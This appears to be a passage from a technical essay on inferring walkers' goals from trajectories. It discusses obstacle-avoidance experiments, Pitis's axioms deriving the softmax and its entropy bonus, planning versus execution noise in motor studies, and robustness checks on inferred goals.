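Some evidence also comes from walking. In *Target position and avoidance margin effects on path planning in obstacle avoidance*, Saeedpour-Parizi, Hassan and colleagues (2021) had 12 students walk past an obstacle to pick up a cup from a bookcase. The gaps beside the obstacle were 25 to 84 centimetres wide. The widths of the gaps accounted for 26% of the variability in which side the students took, the angle of the detour for 39%, and the distance to the obstacle for 35%. These influences are hard to separate, because moving the obstacle sideways widened one gap and also brought its entrance closer to the walker.

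Even if people prefer wide gaps, the reason may be safety rather than the number of paths through them. Suppose a walker's sway has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. With 10 centimetres to spare on each side, she touches an edge on about 5% of passes, and with 20 centimetres, on fewer than one in 10,000. Widening the gap further makes her no safer in practice, but a softmax that counts every path through the gap keeps raising the probability that she chooses it.

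A walker may also value a junction because it lets her decide later. If each of two streets floods on one day in ten, independently of the other, a junction that leads to both is useless on only one day in a hundred. The paths around the two sides of a flower bed would not give her this protection, because they would flood together.

Kappen shows that putting off a decision can be the best plan. If the two openings lie one unit to either side of the walker and the pushes have variance $\nu$ per unit of time, she should steer for the middle until the time left falls below $1/\nu$. Her early steps are therefore poor evidence of which opening she will take.

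Knies and colleagues link the ordinary recursive logit to what the economist David Kreps called a "preference for flexibility". Their choice-aversion parameter $\kappa$, which they estimate from data, sets the strength of this preference. At $\kappa=0.2$, their estimate for Swedish drivers, a second exit makes a junction more attractive if that exit is less than about 1.9 points worse than the first.

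### The axioms behind the softmax

Pitis defends the softmax as a rule for how an artificial agent *should* choose, unlike Luce, who wanted to describe people. The argument separates *chance*, where the world imposes an outcome, from *choice*, where the agent could still do something else. For chance, Pitis keeps the standard axioms of expected utility, under which a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, and requires preferences to stay consistent over time. For choice, Pitis adds two axioms:

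- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. An action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if it could no longer take that action.
- **Monotonicity.** Better actions are more probable, and improving an action never lowers the value of the agent's situation.

With three or more actions, these axioms force the softmax. Let $\psi(d)$ be the odds between two actions whose values differ by $d$. The odds of $a$ against $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ against $b$ times the odds of $b$ against $c$, so

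$$\psi(d_1+d_2)=\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d)=e^{\beta d}$, which give the softmax. With only two actions there is no such chain, and many other rules satisfy the axiom.

The entropy bonus comes from the part of IIA about values. Let $f(p)$ be the value the agent loses when it can no longer take an action that had probability $p$. If the agent acquires three actions one at a time, their total value must be the same whatever the order. Pitis proves that, given the softmax and monotonicity, only one function works:

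$$f(p)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1-p)$$

At $\beta=1$, an agent with three equally good actions loses 0.41 points when one disappears and another 0.69 when a second does. The total is $\log 3$, about 1.10, which is the entropy of an even choice among three actions. In general, the value of a choice is the log-sum, which equals the average value of the actions plus $1/\beta$ times the entropy.

Near-duplicates conflict with this part of IIA. In Pitis's example of ten paraphrases and one distinct reply, all 11 are equally probable, so losing one paraphrase must be as bad for the agent as losing the only reply with a different meaning. Pitis calls the requirement a strong assumption and says much of the proof depends on it. Pitis also concedes that the axioms assume the value of choosing and don't explain it.

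In practice, IIA lets engineers add or remove actions without recalibrating the others. A common rule without this property is ε-greedy, which might, for example, take the best action 90% of the time and otherwise pick at random from the whole list. With two actions, the odds in favour of the better one are 19:1. Adding a third, useless action changes them to 28:1, whereas under the softmax they would stay the same. Pitis considers IIA compelling when actions are independent, but says that it fails when they are similar or correlated, and advises against the softmax in that case.

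The theorem applies IIA separately in each state. Pitis does not settle whether the odds between two whole trajectories are therefore independent of the other trajectories. They are in a deterministic environment without discounting, because the stepwise probabilities multiply to give the trajectory softmax.

With discounting, IIA can fail for whole paths even when it holds at every junction. Suppose that in the three-path network the agent multiplies the value of the next state by 0.9, and that all three paths have equal discounted returns. At $\beta=1$, the second branch adds $0.9\log 2$ to the value of the shared road instead of $\log 2$. The lone path then has probability $1/(1+2^{0.9})$, or about 0.35. If one branch closes, the odds between the lone path and the remaining overlapping path change from 1.07:1 to 1:1.

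Even without discounting, IIA may be well justified between actions but poorly justified between trajectories. The streets leaving each junction may be quite different from one another, while many trajectories through the town share most of their length.

### Telling noise in choosing from noise in executing

An observer usually sees only the path a walker followed, which may differ from the one she intended. If she aims for path $a$ with probability $P(a)$ and then follows path $x$ with probability $p(x\mid a)$, the observer sees

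$$P(x)=\sum_a P(a)\,p(x\mid a)$$

Zandonati and colleagues similarly distinguish the rationality of a strategy from the rationality of its execution. Physical noise can justify counting paths in $p(x\mid a)$. Whether the copies should also count in $P(a)$ depends on what the walker treats as a separate option.

Experimenters can measure planning noise and execution noise separately. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, asked ten people to point at one of four overlapping targets. In some blocks the target never changed and people had a full second to react, so the spread of their endpoints served as a measure of execution noise. In others the target varied and they had to react quickly. When the reaction-time limit was tighter, average reaction time fell from about 202 to 154 milliseconds and the endpoints spread out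 more, although the time allowed for the movement was the same. Schach and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to planning noise.

In *Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* (Chen, Mohr and Galea, 2017), twenty-four people searched for hidden curved paths, guided only by a score for each attempt. In one task they drew the path with a finger. In the other, which removed execution noise altogether, they clicked on a grid whose cells stood for directions and curvatures. They reached about 50 points out of 50 by clicking but only 41 by drawing. Chen and colleagues measured each person's motor noise by having them trace visible paths. When they added noise of that size to the clicking task for six new people, the learning curves for clicking and drawing closely matched.

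Tracing isolates execution noise imperfectly. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling* argues that some variability in movement comes from planning. Wolf and colleagues point out that a person's aim may drift between attempts, so they calculate an upper and a lower limit for motor noise.

A similar experiment could test the possible explanations of the left/right example, because they predict different results. Participants would first follow a marked line, to show how much they sway. They would then choose on a screen between one path on the left and either one or three near-identical paths on the right, without having to walk them. Finally, they would walk past a real obstacle while the experimenter varied the width of the right-hand gap and kept the length of the detour fixed.

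| Explanation | Extra copies on the screen | Wider right-hand gap on foot |
|---|---|---|
| People choose noisily among all paths | More choose right | More go right, whether they are steady or not |
| People choose a side and sway on the way | No change | More unsteady walkers end up on the right, without having aimed there |
| People allow for their own sway | No change | More unsteady walkers aim right from the start |
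| People choose a side and walk steadily | No change | No change |

### Four checks on an inferred goal

A modeller who can't run such an experiment can still test whether an inferred goal depends on how the trajectories were counted, most simply by adding copies of an option and recomputing. Suppose a walker passes an obstacle six times on the right and four times on the left, and an observer knows that she prefers one side by one point, but not which side. With one trajectory on each side, even prior odds and $\beta=1$, the softmax gives an 88% probability that she prefers right. If the observer lists two more copies of the right-hand trajectory, the same ten walks give a 94% probability that she prefers left.

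Nested logit with $\lambda=0.25$ does better, but the probability that she prefers right still falls from 88% to 68%. In a model that merges the copies, it stays at 88%. The observer should worry if copies change which goal is most probable, or change its probability enough to affect a decision, unless the added trajectories represent extra physical width that she could end up in by accident.

If the normaliser comes from a sample, the modeller should also redraw the sampled trajectories. Random differences between draws should roughly halve each time the sample size quadruples. If the favoured goal still changes between draws at the largest sample the modeller can compute, the data can't support a conclusion about which goal is favoured.

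Drawing new samples with the same program cannot reveal a bias in how it draws them, so the modeller should also try a different program, such as one that varies the routes more widely. A difference between programs that persists in large samples is more serious, because the sampling method is then acting as a reference measure. Agreement between samples does not prove that they are accurate, and the softmax's steadiness in the pooled robot-arm test does not prove that it is accurate either.

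Another check is to change the coordinates. Suppose the walker covers 1,200 metres at 1.8 metres per second. One hypothesis is that she is indifferent between all speeds from 1 to 2 metres per second. The other is that she insists on at least 1.5 and is indifferent between speeds from 1.5 to 2. If the observer describes walks by speed, the second hypothesis puts all its probability on half the range, so the observation favours it by a factor of two. If the observer describes them by duration, the second hypothesis allows only walks of 600 to 800 seconds out of a range from 600 to 1,200, so the observation favours it by a factor of three.

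Starting from even odds, the probability that she insists on speed is 67% under one description and 75% under the other. For a grid, the modeller can do the equivalent check by halving the time step while keeping the returns the same. If the conclusion depends on the coordinates or the step, the modeller needs a reason to prefer one description, such as a measurement of how the person's movements vary.

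The last check needs choices from at least two menus. Pitis suggests fixing two actions and seeing whether their log-odds change when other actions are added or removed. In the left/right example with equal returns, the softmax predicts that the odds between the left trajectory and one particular right-hand trajectory should stay at 1:1 when two copies of the right-hand one are added. If people merge the copies, the odds should rise to 3:1. A shift towards the option without copies is therefore a reason to stop counting every trajectory, while stable odds are a reason to continue, even if the trajectories look alike to the modeller.

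About 60 independent choices per menu would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 50% and 25% going left, but detecting partial merging would take more choices. Ideally, the same person would choose from both menus, since differences in taste within a group can also shift the overall odds.
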